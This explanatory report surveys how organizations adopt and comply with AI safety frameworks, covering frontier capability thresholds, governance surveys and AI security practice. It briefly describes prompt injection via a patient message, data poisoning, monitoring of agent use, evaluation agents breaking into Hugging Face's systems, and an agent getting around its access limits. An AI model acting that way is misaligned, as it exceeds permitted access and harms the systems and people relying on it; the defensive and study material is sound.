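# How Far Organizations Follow Published AI Safety Frameworks

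## What AI safety frameworks are and what it means to follow one

An AI safety framework is a published document on how an organization should identify, reduce and account for the risks of artificial intelligence. Companies, government agencies, standards bodies and groups of volunteers have written them, and the best known date from 2023 or later. Some apply only to frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Others apply to the many more organizations that buy AI or build on it, such as a bank that uses a model to screen loan applications or a software firm that adds a chatbot to its product.

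Few of these frameworks carry legal penalties, so their effect depends on whether organizations choose to follow them. "Follow" can mean several things. A company may publish a framework and never use it, or observe every rule in one and still cause the harm the rules were meant to prevent.

### How a capability threshold triggers a safeguard

Since 2023, frontier developers have published their own policies on catastrophic risk, usually called frontier safety frameworks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability in a model that trigger stated safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that reduces risk, such as monitoring users, training the model to refuse dangerous requests, or tightening security around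 the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model (whoever copies them has the model). All twelve include safeguards for release, but only eight include conditions for halting development. Bengio, Clare and colleagues call the logic behind these thresholds an if-then commitment in the second *International AI Safety Report* (2026). For example, if a model can meaningfully help novices make and use a biological weapon, the developer will add security and monitoring.

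OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, OpenAI commits not to release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems with no human involved, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards to require, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the advice,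 and a board committee oversees the decisions.

A model reached the Critical level for the first time in the summer of 2026. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity for a forthcoming model, Astra. It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of the weights, extended automated monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, adds that staff have 30 minutes to establish that a highest-priority monitoring alert is false, and that OpenAI otherwise expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used computing power equal to roughly 20%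 of the computing power it monitored.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by September 1, further tests had convinced the company that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, and that it judged the new safeguards sufficient for release. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

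The threshold was not the only trigger. Shortly before, agents in one of OpenAI's hacking evaluations had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after the incident, and it cites both the incident and the Astra results as its reasons for slowing down. It is therefore hard to say how much the company would have done because of the framework alone. This whole account also comes from OpenAI, including the judgment that the safeguards were good enough.

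### Guides, standards, lists, pledges and laws

Most organizations will never train a model like Astra, and the documents that concern them look quite different. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The central part, set out in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), divides the work into four functions: govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (describe a system, its setting and the people it could hurt), measure (test and track the risks) and manage (decide which risks to treat, and treat them). NIST intends "govern" to run through all of an organization's risk management, while teams can apply the other three to a single system. NIST says the actions under each function are not a checklist and need not come in any order. This makes it easy to adopt only part of the framework, but it also means there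 is no pass mark, so an outsider would struggle to show that an organization had failed to follow it.

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, in December 2023. It requires top managers to assign responsibility for AI, and it requires the organization to assess its risks, choose controls, keep records, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside certification body can check whether an organization meets these requirements and issue a certificate. The certificate is evidence of how the organization manages AI, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular model is safe.

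Security specialists use a more concrete kind of document, a list of threats or controls. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit, ranks the ten most serious weaknesses in software built on language models. Prompt injection is first in the 2025 edition. In this attack, text that the model reads, such as an email or a web page, changes its behavior in ways the developer did not intend.

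A pledge is a public promise, made to a government or at a summit, that carries no legal penalty if broken. In May 2024, for example, 16 developers pledged at a summit in Seoul to publish frontier safety frameworks. Bengio and colleagues report that 17 Chinese companies made their own pledges later that year through the AI Industry Alliance of China. Laws have also begun to refer to frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), for instance, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" one.

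| Kind | Example | Author | Addressee | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety framework | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | The developer | The developer's own staff | Not by itself; a law may attach to it |
| Government risk guide | NIST AI Risk Management Framework | A federal agency | Any organization that builds or uses AI | No |
| Certifiable standard | ISO/IEC 42001 | International standards committees | Any organization that builds or uses AI | Only on those that want the certificate or accept it in a contract |
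| Security list | OWASP's ten weaknesses | Volunteer specialists | Software developers and security teams | No |
| Pledge | Seoul commitments | Governments and companies | The signatories | In reputation only |
| Law | SB 53 | A legislature | Large frontier developers | Yes |

### Five steps from text to effect

Getting from a framework to its effect on the world takes five steps: publishing, adopting, implementing, complying and reducing harm. An organization can complete one step and fail at the next. For example, an invented company, Larkfield, sells hospitals a program that sorts patients' messages by urgency. Its managers draft an AI policy with one firm rule. Staff must test the program on 1,000 past messages before each update, and the company can't release the update if the program misses more than 2% of the urgent ones.

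Publishing a framework means putting its text where outsiders can read it. Hospitals can't hold Larkfield to its draft while the text is only on an internal drive. Governments also sometimes finalize a framework without publishing it. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 and did not release it.

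Larkfield then posts the policy on its website. Adoption is a separate act, in which an organization decides or states that it uses a framework. The marketing department can post a policy that the engineering managers never agreed to apply, and a hospital that reads the website cannot tell whether they agreed.

Implementation consists of the staff, procedures and tools that put a framework into effect. Even if Larkfield's chief executive announces that the policy covers every product, the company may have no test messages and nobody whose job is to run the test. Help with implementation is uneven. In *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025) distinguish frameworks, which deal with what an organization should do and why, from tools, which deal with how to do it. They collected 226 tools and found that most serve AI designers and developers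 while they handle data and build models. Far fewer serve an organization's leaders or the people its systems affect.

A year later, Larkfield has its test messages and a safety officer who must sign each release. One December, an update misses 3% of the urgent messages, but a large hospital is waiting for it, and the officer signs. Larkfield has implemented its policy but has not complied with it, because complying means doing what the text requires in a given case.

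How hard it is to comply with a framework depends on its wording. Anthropic, a frontier developer, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, reports that the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets safety goals, which it expressly distinguishes from "hard commitments", and promises that the company will publicly grade its progress on them. Anthropic would have broken the first version by continuing without adequate safeguards, but it can miss a 2026 goal and still comply if it openly reports the miss.

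At Larkfield, a new safety officer blocks every update that fails the test, but patients who write in Spanish still wait too long because all 1,000 test messages are in English. The company complies in full while the harm continues. Evidence about this last step is generally thin. Kuehnert and colleagues found some mention that the creators had checked usability or effectiveness for only 36.3% of the tools they collected, and they counted even a hypothetical case study as a check. The steps also don't have to come in order. A competitor that has never adopted a framework may test its program carefully in five languages, so a good safety record doesn't prove that a company follows a framework.

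### Two kinds of decoupling

Organization theorists call a lasting gap of this sort decoupling. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan used the term in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), where they argued that organizations often adopt formal structures because the world around them regards those structures as proper, whether or not they help with the work. When the formal rules would interfere with daily business, they argued, organizations keep the two separate and avoid close inspection that would expose the difference.

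In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two kinds of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, an organization has a policy but doesn't carry it out, or routinely breaks it, as Larkfield did while it had a testing rule and nobody to run the test. In means–ends decoupling, the organization does carry out the policy, often at real expense, but the practice has little connection with the purpose. The faithfully run English-only test is an example. Bromley and Powell thought means–ends decoupling was becoming more common, because outside pressure for monitoring and evaluation makes it harder to leave a policy unimplemented but does little to show that the policy works. If they are right, stricter checks on whether companies comply with AI frameworks will reduce policy–practice decoupling but could hide means–ends decoupling.

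Decoupling is a lasting pattern, so a single sign-off despite failed tests in December is a breach, and it becomes decoupling only if Larkfield makes a regular practice of it.

Decoupling also differs from lying, because it requires no false statement. Larkfield lies if it tells a hospital that it ran a test when it knows that it did not. In decoupling, everyone involved may be sincere, with the executive believing that the engineers run the test and the engineers taking the policy for a statement of values. Decoupling differs from incapacity too. Larkfield may want a Spanish test but be unable to find clinicians who can label the messages. Sometimes the whole field lacks the means, as when Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a risk threshold.

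People can also disagree in good faith about what a framework's text means. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. One reader could argue that "halt" covers all work on the model. Another could argue that OpenAI met the condition once it had specified adequate controls, and that work under those controls could continue.

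These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. A penalty may deter a company from lying, but it doesn't help one that lacks the staff or the science to follow its framework. Resolving a disagreement over wording requires a clearer text or someone with the authority to interpret it.

### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have five main ways to find out how far organizations get through these steps. Surveys reach many organizations and show how many say they have adopted a framework, but respondents may flatter their employer or not know the answer. Interviews show why a policy stalls, but they rely on small samples of people willing to talk. Scoring public documents against fixed criteria lets researchers compare companies on equal terms, but a company can score badly because it doesn't publish its good work, or score well because it writes well about work it neglects.

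Auditors see internal evidence that the public does not, but they check it only against agreed criteria, and the results often stay private. Disputed cases, in which critics compare a company's conduct with its own framework, can show in detail how well the framework worked under pressure. But critics pick these cases because something looked wrong, so the cases cannot show how often companies comply. For frontier developers, all of this evidence is recent. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that outside assessments of compliance remained limited, partly because little information was public and no standardized external audits existed.

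## How many organizations say they have adopted a framework

METR could compare frontier developers' frameworks one by one because there are so few of these developers. For other organizations, the main evidence on adoption comes from surveys in which one employee answers for the whole organization, and the result is the share of those employees who said yes. Pollsters also tend to ask about something looser than a published framework, such as "an AI policy" or "AI governance". A company with a full program built on NIST's guide could answer yes, and so could a company with a two-page memo on what staff may type into a chatbot. Larkfield's chief executive could truthfully have said yes in the year when the company had a testing rule but no one to run the test.

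### The share falls as the wording gets stricter

The highest recent figure comes from the American Arbitration Association, a nonprofit that settles business disputes outside the courts. It had the research firm iResearch survey 500 senior legal and executive leaders at US and Canadian organizations with annual revenue of at least $100 million. The association's press release, *Most Organizations Have AI Governance; Few Say It Works in Practice* (2026), reports that 87% have "some form of AI governance in place". Its longer summary, *The AI Governance Gap* (2026), describes the same 87% as having formal principles or policies, a stricter description that would exclude an organization with only an informal committee.

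Only 22% said that their governance works effectively in practice, while 56% described good structures with inconsistent execution and 20% saw a significant gap between policy and practice. These answers add up to 98%, although only 87% had formal governance. The association may have put the question only to those 87%, in which case the 22% is about 19% of the whole sample. Or some leaders may have judged structures that their organizations never formally set up. Either way, about one in five said that their governance works. Morrison (2026), in *AI Governance*, describes a similar pattern in a Conference Board survey of 130 executives at large companies, where formal principles were common but implementation was uneven.

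ISACA, a professional association for people who audit, secure and govern computer systems, uses a stricter measure. In its *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), 38% of respondents said their organization has a formal, comprehensive AI policy. Another 30% reported a limited policy, which brings the total to 68%, and 25% reported none.

The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) and Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, asked a much easier question: "Is your organization currently working on AI governance?" In their *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, 77% of more than 670 respondents in 45 countries said yes. A company that had only held a first meeting on the subject could also have said yes. The answers date from spring 2024.

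The report is more useful on who does AI governance work and what obstacles they face. Half of AI governance professionals work in ethics, compliance, privacy or legal teams. The most common obstacles were a poor understanding of AI and a poor understanding of the organization's obligations, each named by 49% of respondents. Only 10% named a lack of board support. Asked what makes it hard to report on AI governance, 61% cited a lack of tangible metrics. The report's case studies suggest that companies typically write a policy while their use of AI is small, and assign dedicated staff only once AI becomes central to their strategy.

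Gradient Flow (2025), a research and newsletter publisher, surveyed 351 people in early 2025 with sponsorship from Pacific AI, a governance vendor. Three-quarters reported a policy on permitted uses of AI, but smaller shares reported a role or office for AI governance (59%), a plan for responding to AI incidents (54%), monitoring of AI systems in production (48%), and tools for reporting AI incidents (16%). Gradient Flow warns that yes-or-no questions do not show how extensive any of these measures are.

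Two companies that sell compliance services asked about finished programs. AuditBoard's *Benchmarking AI governance* (2025) covers more than 400 governance, risk and compliance staff. Schellman (2026), an audit and certification firm, surveyed 525 US professionals who evaluate, deploy, secure or govern AI.

| Survey | Who answered | What they said their organization had | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
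| American Arbitration Association, 2026 | 500 senior leaders, US and Canada, revenue of $100 million or more | Formal AI governance principles or policies | 87% |
| IAPP and Credo AI, 2025 | 670+ people in 45 countries | Current work on AI governance | 77% |
| Gradient Flow, 2025 | 351 people, mostly with US operations | A policy on permitted uses of AI | 75% |
| Schellman, 2026 | 525 US professionals, companies with 500 or more employees | A formal AI governance policy | 57% |
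| ISACA, 2026 | 3,400+ audit, security and governance staff worldwide | A formal, comprehensive AI policy | 38% |
| Schellman, 2026 | As above | A fully mature governance program | 27% |
| AuditBoard, 2025 | 400+ governance, risk and compliance staff | A fully implemented governance program | 25% |
| American Arbitration Association, 2026 | As above | Governance that works effectively | 22% |

The samples differ, but the wording of the questions seems to explain much of the spread in results. Even within Schellman's survey, 57% said they maintain a formal AI governance policy, while 64% said they have a formal acceptable-use policy and actively communicate it to employees. Some respondents evidently did not regard acceptable-use rules as a governance policy. Anyone who quotes an adoption figure from these surveys therefore needs to quote the question too.

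### Could you pass an audit?

In spring 2026, two firms asked business people almost the same question and published results that seem to conflict. Schellman reported that 74% believed their organization could pass an AI compliance audit today. The accounting and consulting firm Grant Thornton, in its *2026 AI Impact Survey Report*, reported that 78% lacked strong confidence that they could pass an independent AI governance audit within 90 days.

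The answer scale alone could produce both numbers. Grant Thornton's 78% appears to include everyone who gave any answer weaker than "very confident". If 22 out of 100 executives were very confident of passing, 52 thought they would probably pass, and 26 doubted it, a pollster who asked whether they could pass would count 74 yes answers. A pollster who counted everyone without strong confidence would get 78.

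The middle group of 52 is invented, but a large middle group is realistic. When the American Arbitration Association asked the 500 leaders in its survey whether they could produce sufficient evidence of their AI governance decisions for regulators, auditors or courts, 22% were very confident and 72% were somewhat confident. The association could accurately have reported either that 94% had at least some confidence or that 78% lacked strong confidence.

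The two firms also surveyed different kinds of people. Schellman's respondents all helped evaluate, deploy, secure or govern AI, so many of them were assessing their own work. Of Grant Thornton's 950 senior leaders, 390 worked in operations, 313 in finance and 234 in IT. Grant Thornton found that 54% of chief operating officers worried about regulatory uncertainty over AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence), compared with 20% of chief information and technology officers. A sample with more technologists would probably have been more confident about an audit.

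The mix of companies surveyed could matter even more. In Grant Thornton's data, 7% of respondents at organizations still piloting AI were very confident of passing, compared with 74% at organizations that had fully integrated it. None of the 28 respondents at the earliest stage were very confident. An overall figure could therefore fall almost anywhere in between, depending on how many advanced users a pollster reaches.

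The wording of the audit probably had some effect. A "compliance audit" suggests a check against known rules, which a company's own staff might carry out, while an "independent governance audit" suggests an outsider who wants records of who approved each system and why. The effect of the time limit is harder to judge. Taken literally, 90 days is more generous than today, because a company that could pass now could presumably still pass next month. But the limit may lower confidence by making the audit sound as if it were actually scheduled, while "today" may mean little more than "as things stand". In Grant Thornton's report, 78% lack "strong confidence", but in its press release the same 78% lack "full confidence", which is a weaker criticism.

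Neither firm's figures come from audits. Schellman's 27% is the share who called their own programs fully mature, but its headline presents them as the ones who "actually are" ready, in contrast to the 74% who say they are. A company can meet an auditor's criteria with a program that still needs work. Similarly, Grant Thornton's data show that leaders of organizations with fully integrated AI are ten times more likely to feel very confident about passing an independent audit, but the firm writes that these organizations are ten times more likely to pass one.

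### What companies disclose

Company disclosures provide another measure of adoption that doesn't rely on survey answers from employees. The Thomson Reuters Foundation examined what 1,000 companies in 13 sectors disclosed. *New data reveals AI governance gap between policy and practice* (Fowler, 2026) reports that 48% disclosed an AI strategy or guidelines. Among those companies, 76% reported management oversight, and 41% reported making their AI policies accessible to employees or requiring employees to acknowledge them. These groups make up about 36% and 20% of all 1,000 companies.

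These figures are well below the 87% in the American Arbitration Association's survey. Part of the difference comes from the samples, since the association surveyed only large North American organizations and the foundation covered companies around the world. But a gap remains even within the Americas, where Fowler reports that only 38% of companies published an AI policy. Companies can have internal policies that they never mention in public, so disclosure counts tend to understate adoption, while surveys of governance staff probably overstate it. The true share for large companies most likely lies between the disclosure and survey figures, although the samples differ too much to treat these as strict limits.

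A company's silence is also hard to interpret. Fowler treats the 41% as a sign that many policies exist only on paper. Some of the remaining companies may keep their policies from staff, but others may circulate them and see no reason to tell investors, and the foundation's data don't show which.

Disclosures show commitment to outside frameworks more clearly, because a company that commits publicly to one usually names it. The first finding listed in the Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026) is that such public commitment "remains low". Companies also disclose more about the risks AI poses to their business than about how they manage those risks. Fowler cites a count in which the share of S&P 500 companies that reported a material risk from AI rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025.

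### Named frameworks and certificates

There is much less evidence on the adoption of particular frameworks than on "AI governance" in general. For the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, the best figure in these surveys measures familiarity. In Gradient Flow's survey, 30% of respondents said their development teams had received education on it, more than for any other law or standard on the list. Among technical leaders the figure was 40%, and 31% of them reported education on ISO standards such as ISO/IEC 42001. These figures don't measure adoption, because a team can be trained on NIST's framework without applying it, and a legal department can apply it without training the developers. NIST issues no certificates, so there is also no register from which to count the organizations that use its framework.

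There is no official count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a summary of the yearly count of ISO certificates, covers 16 standards but not ISO/IEC 42001. NovelVista's *$440M Market Growth, the Rise of ISO/IEC 42001* (2026) reports an industry estimate of roughly 350 certified organizations by mid-2026. NovelVista sells training for the standard and labels the number as unofficial, so the estimate deserves little weight on its own. It is consistent, though, with a remark by the certifier BSI (2026) that only a small number of organizations had a certificate by April. Boston Consulting Group (BCG) announced in January 2026 that it had been among the first 100 organizations certified worldwide, but this is hard to verify without a public list.

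For scale, GlobalSTD's summary gives 96,709 valid certificates in 2024 for ISO/IEC 27001, the much older information security standard. If the estimate of 350 is roughly right, there is one AI management certificate for about every 280 security certificates. The security count is also unreliable. It was 47,291 a year earlier, and a doubling in one year looks more like a change in reporting than a rush of new certificates.

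Tesseract Academy's *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026) explains why outsiders struggle to count certified organizations. The main international database of certificates does not let users list them by certifier. Tesseract, a training and consulting company, also searched the public register of the United Kingdom's accreditation body, which approves certifiers. It found no mention of ISO/IEC 42001 in 9,278 records, even though BSI had announced nine months earlier that this body had accredited it for the standard.

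The numbers are low partly because the system is new. Accredited certification began only in 2024–2025, according to *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for language-model applications. ISO/IEC 42006, which defines a competent certifier, came out in July 2025, about 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001. The small number of certificates is therefore weak evidence of how many organizations use ISO/IEC 42001 without paying for an audit. Certificates are also a limited measure of adoption because each organization declares which of the standard's 38 listed controls apply to it.

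An academic survey avoids some of the problems with certificates and yes-or-no questions by asking about specific measures. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (2024), by Reuel and colleagues, introduces a maturity model that rates how fully organizations have put responsible-AI practices into effect. The model covers organization-wide processes for governance, risk management, and monitoring and control. It also covers measures applied to individual AI systems to reduce risks such as discrimination, unreliability and loss of privacy. The survey found significant progress but also gaps in implementation that could increase risks to the public. This approach can identify a company that has a committee but no tests. A question about whether the company has a policy would miss this. The results still depend on organizations describing themselves accurately. Surveys of particular security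 measures, and interviews with the people who apply frameworks, get closer to daily practice.

### Which findings survive the biases

Most of these surveys reach people who already work on governance. ISACA and the IAPP are associations for such people, and Gradient Flow recruited partly through Pacific AI's newsletter. These surveys are unlikely to reach companies where nobody is responsible for AI rules, which pushes the adoption figures up. Respondents may also not know the answer. In ISACA's 2026 poll, 39% did not know whether their organization had a documented process for shutting down or overriding an AI system, and 56% did not know how long it would take to halt one after a security incident.

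The sponsors have a commercial interest too. Schellman certifies companies to ISO/IEC 42001, Grant Thornton sells advice, ISACA sells credentials in AI audit and risk, and Credo AI sells software. They gain if customers believe that having a policy is not enough, and nearly all of them report a gap between policy and practice. They gain little by exaggerating how many companies have a policy. A sponsor can make the gap look larger without falsifying anything, by choosing where to draw the line between confident and unconfident respondents and which result to put in the headline.

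Survey sponsors can also read too much into a single question. The American Arbitration Association concludes that weak governance is not a resources problem because only 6% of its respondents chose adequate resources as what most separates effective from ineffective governance. But a lack of resources may still hold back about a third of organizations. When the IAPP asked about obstacles, 37% said they had too few AI resources for the governance work required and 32% cited budget constraints. Gradient Flow found that 34% lacked budget or resources.

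Few respondents make strong claims about their organization's governance, and this finding is more reliable than the headline percentages. Across four surveys, between 22% and 27% said that their governance works, that their program is fully implemented or mature, or that they are very confident of passing an audit or producing evidence. The similarity of these figures may partly reflect a general reluctance to choose the top answer on any scale. The true share is probably not much higher, since respondents had reason to flatter their employers.

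Adoption is also rising. The share of ISACA's respondents who reported a comprehensive AI policy at their organization rose from 15% in 2024 to 28% in 2025 and 38% in 2026. The 2024 figure comes from a trade magazine's report on the poll, HRD's *'Significantly lacking': Organisations falling short on AI policies*. ISACA polls similar people each year, so its biases should affect the trend less than the level. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) cites a Stanford report finding that AI governance roles grew 17% in 2025.

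Organizations that use AI heavily report much more governance. In the American Arbitration Association's survey, 63% of extensive users had a clear process for escalating problems, compared with 3% of limited users. Schellman found AI agents in production at 78% of organizations with mature governance and 22% of those with developing programs. Both Schellman and Grant Thornton take such differences to mean that governance helps companies expand their use of AI, but the surveys can't establish that because each was conducted at a single point in time. Heavy use may force a company to build controls, or a large budget may pay for both. The IAPP says its data do not show which came first.

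The gap between large and small firms is the best supported of these findings. Gradient Flow reports that 77% of companies with more than 5,000 employees have AI policies, compared with 55% of those with 500 or fewer, and that 62% and 36% have a governance role or office. Small firms use less AI, which could have explained the difference, but Gradient Flow excluded respondents whose organizations had no active interest in generative AI. Its sample contains only about 100 small firms and 80 large ones, so the 22-point gap in policies has a standard error of about 7 points, but chance alone would rarely produce a gap that wide. The IAPP also found that signs of mature governance, such as confidence in complying with the EU's AI Act, were more common at larger organizations.

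The highest adoption figures come from surveys of large companies. The American Arbitration Association and Schellman both excluded companies with less than $100 million in annual revenue, and Schellman also excluded those with fewer than 500 employees. Given the size gap, adoption among all businesses is almost certainly lower.

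## How far AI security guidance is put into practice

Studies since 2020 have found that companies generally keep up their ordinary defenses, such as firewalls and password rules, but do much less to protect the AI itself. This only partly supports the expectation that companies follow AI security guidance more closely than other frameworks. One reason for that expectation is that most companies have some security in place before they buy any AI. Another is that security guidance mostly deals with particular measures, and researchers can ask an organization whether it has taken them, whereas companies can call almost anything AI governance.

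### What the guidance adds to ordinary IT security

Larkfield, the invented company whose program sorts patients' messages by urgency, could have strong passwords, up-to-date software and staff who recognize fraudulent emails, and an attacker could still manipulate its model. The attacker could send a message that includes an instruction to treat every other complaint as minor. The firewall would let it through because it is an ordinary message from an ordinary account, and the program might obey it. This weakness, called prompt injection, is first on OWASP's list.

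Guidance on AI security therefore goes beyond the usual controls. An organization should know where its training data came from, because an attacker who slips examples into the data can change what the model learns (data poisoning). It should also guard the model weights, test the model on inputs written to fool it, and limit the tools the model can use, such as an email account or a customer database, so that a manipulated model can do little damage. Larkfield's 1,000 test messages come from real patients, so a good score on them is not evidence of how the program would handle an attack.

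*Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, says OWASP's list turns complex ideas into clear instructions, but mostly covers language models and doesn't classify attackers' methods in detail. MITRE, a US nonprofit that runs research centers for the federal government, catalogs attackers' methods in a database called ATLAS. Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF), from 2023, advises companies to extend their existing security controls to their AI systems.

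The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary. Its 13 principles run from secure design to the disposal of old models and data. Organizations that commented on a draft asked for help applying it, according to the page *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT therefore commissioned an implementation guide from John Sotiropoulos, who also co-leads the work on OWASP's list.

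The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) then built a standard on the code. An early version expanded the 13 principles into 72 that an organization can track, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. ETSI published the newer version, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, in December 2025, and the UK plans to align its code with it.

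### Early studies found little protection

For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed a machine-learning developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organizations. Of the 25 that gave a clear answer, 3 secured their machine-learning systems. The other 22 did not, and they lacked the right tools and wanted guidance. (The paper's introduction puts this group at 25 of 28, which doesn't match the count in its findings.) All 28 thought AI security mattered to their business, but only 6 were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst was more worried about phishing and malware and thought attacks on models looked "futuristic".

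Most of these organizations worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance, health care and government, and all had fairly mature machine-learning projects, so a typical company at the time had probably done no more to secure its systems. Many of the security analysts assumed that popular machine-learning toolkits were already hardened against attack. Siva Kumar and colleagues proposed a shared catalog of attacks on machine learning, preferably an extension of MITRE's catalog of ordinary hacking techniques, and ATLAS now serves as that catalog.

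Later studies examined why protection was so rare. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse et al., 2022), a survey of 139 practitioners, found that organizations had more defenses if they had been exposed to threats or expected to become a target. Surveys may miss some defenses, however. In 13 of the 15 interviews for *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Bieringer, Grosse et al., 2021), practitioners mentioned ordinary defenses such as encryption or passwords, while defenses specific to machine learning came up in 8. Practitioners often used the latter as part of normal data processing and didn't think of them as security. A developer who removes odd training examples to improve accuracy may therefore answer no when a survey asks about AI security measures.

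Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and data engineers for *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*. Almost none had tested, or considered testing, their models against attacks before release, and none monitored them for attacks afterwards. Learning materials were mostly research papers, and employers almost never required staff to know the subject. Mink and colleagues recruited through a freelancing platform and did not set out to measure how common each problem was, so the study is better evidence of why protection is lacking than of how often it is.

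Weaknesses in the defenses partly explain why they aren't used more. Mink and colleagues note that many defenses fail against an attacker who knows about them, while those with mathematical guarantees often make a model less accurate or more complex, so a company that declined to use them in 2023 may have chosen sensibly.

### What businesses do now

The UK government has the best recent figures because it surveys a representative sample of businesses rather than people who already work on AI governance. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) questioned 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025 and found that 31% were using, adopting or considering AI. Of this group, 24% had security practices to manage the risks of AI, another 38% planned to introduce them within a year, and 31% had no plans to.

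The 24% is about 7% of all businesses. It understates protection among businesses already using AI, because its base includes those that are only considering AI and have less to protect. But even if every business with such practices already used AI, they would make up only about 35% of users. Ordinary security measures are much more common. In the same survey, 81% of all businesses had up-to-date malware protection and 74% had firewalls across their networks.

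DSIT's earlier *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024) appears to show more protection. Of the 239 businesses that used AI, 47% had no security practices specific to it and 13% were unsure, which leaves about 40% that had some. The two surveys can't show whether protection rose or fell, because the 2024 survey covered sectors where AI use was likely to be high or where an attack could do the most harm to society, and it was designed to include many medium and large businesses. Its results were also unweighted, and only 3% of the businesses that interviewers called took part.

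Of the businesses in the 2024 survey that had no AI security practices, or no intention of adopting them, 14% said this was because they had not considered the matter or didn't know enough about it, and another 14% because they did not use AI for anything sensitive. The second reason is often a good one, since a shop that uses a chatbot to polish its newsletter may not need much beyond the ordinary rules on confidential data.

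Documented, regularly tested emergency procedures are rare even where people work on AI controls professionally. ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* reports that only 12% of respondents to its 2026 poll had such a process for shutting down or overriding AI systems. In ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape*, 32% believed they could halt an AI system within an hour of a security incident. At least some of the 32% must have been relying on a procedure that their organization had not documented or did not test regularly.

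Firms that sell AI security know the guidance much better. DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026) surveyed 50 such firms, about half the UK market, and found that 92% knew of the UK code and 86% of the ETSI standard. About half already referred to each document when creating or selling services, and said so before interviewers had named either one.

Firms that know of the documents do not necessarily change what they do. They rated the documents' expected influence at 6.1 out of 10 on average. Even many that gave high ratings thought the documents confirmed practices they already had. Others found the wording too general to implement, or already followed OWASP or international standards. The code may still help a firm show customers that its work meets an accepted standard, but only 16% referred to it when dealing with clients.

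### AI agents

An agent can send emails, run code or change files, so an attacker who manipulates one can do more than make it give a wrong answer. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports, from a survey and in-depth interviews, that teams running agents at work consistently ranked security and privacy below output quality and correctness. That ranking is more reasonable given that 52.2% of the systems served a company's own employees and many had human supervision.

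The teams that discussed security in the interviews mostly handled it by restricting what the agent could do. One agent writes bug reports and proposes fixes, but engineers carry them out. Another tests its code changes in a copy of the real system, and a third reaches the company's tools only through an intermediate layer that hides their internal details. One team gave its agent the same access rights as the person using it, but found that the agent could get around those limits when tools or documents had conflicting permissions. These restrictions fit the advice to limit a model's tools, but ordinary caution can also lead engineers to them without any framework.

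Developers who build or use agents without a security team seem to do less. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares four open-source agents and finds that each has only some of the known protections, such as running the agent's tools in an isolated environment or filtering inputs and outputs. It concludes that developers could make agents safer without new research by combining protections already found among the four.

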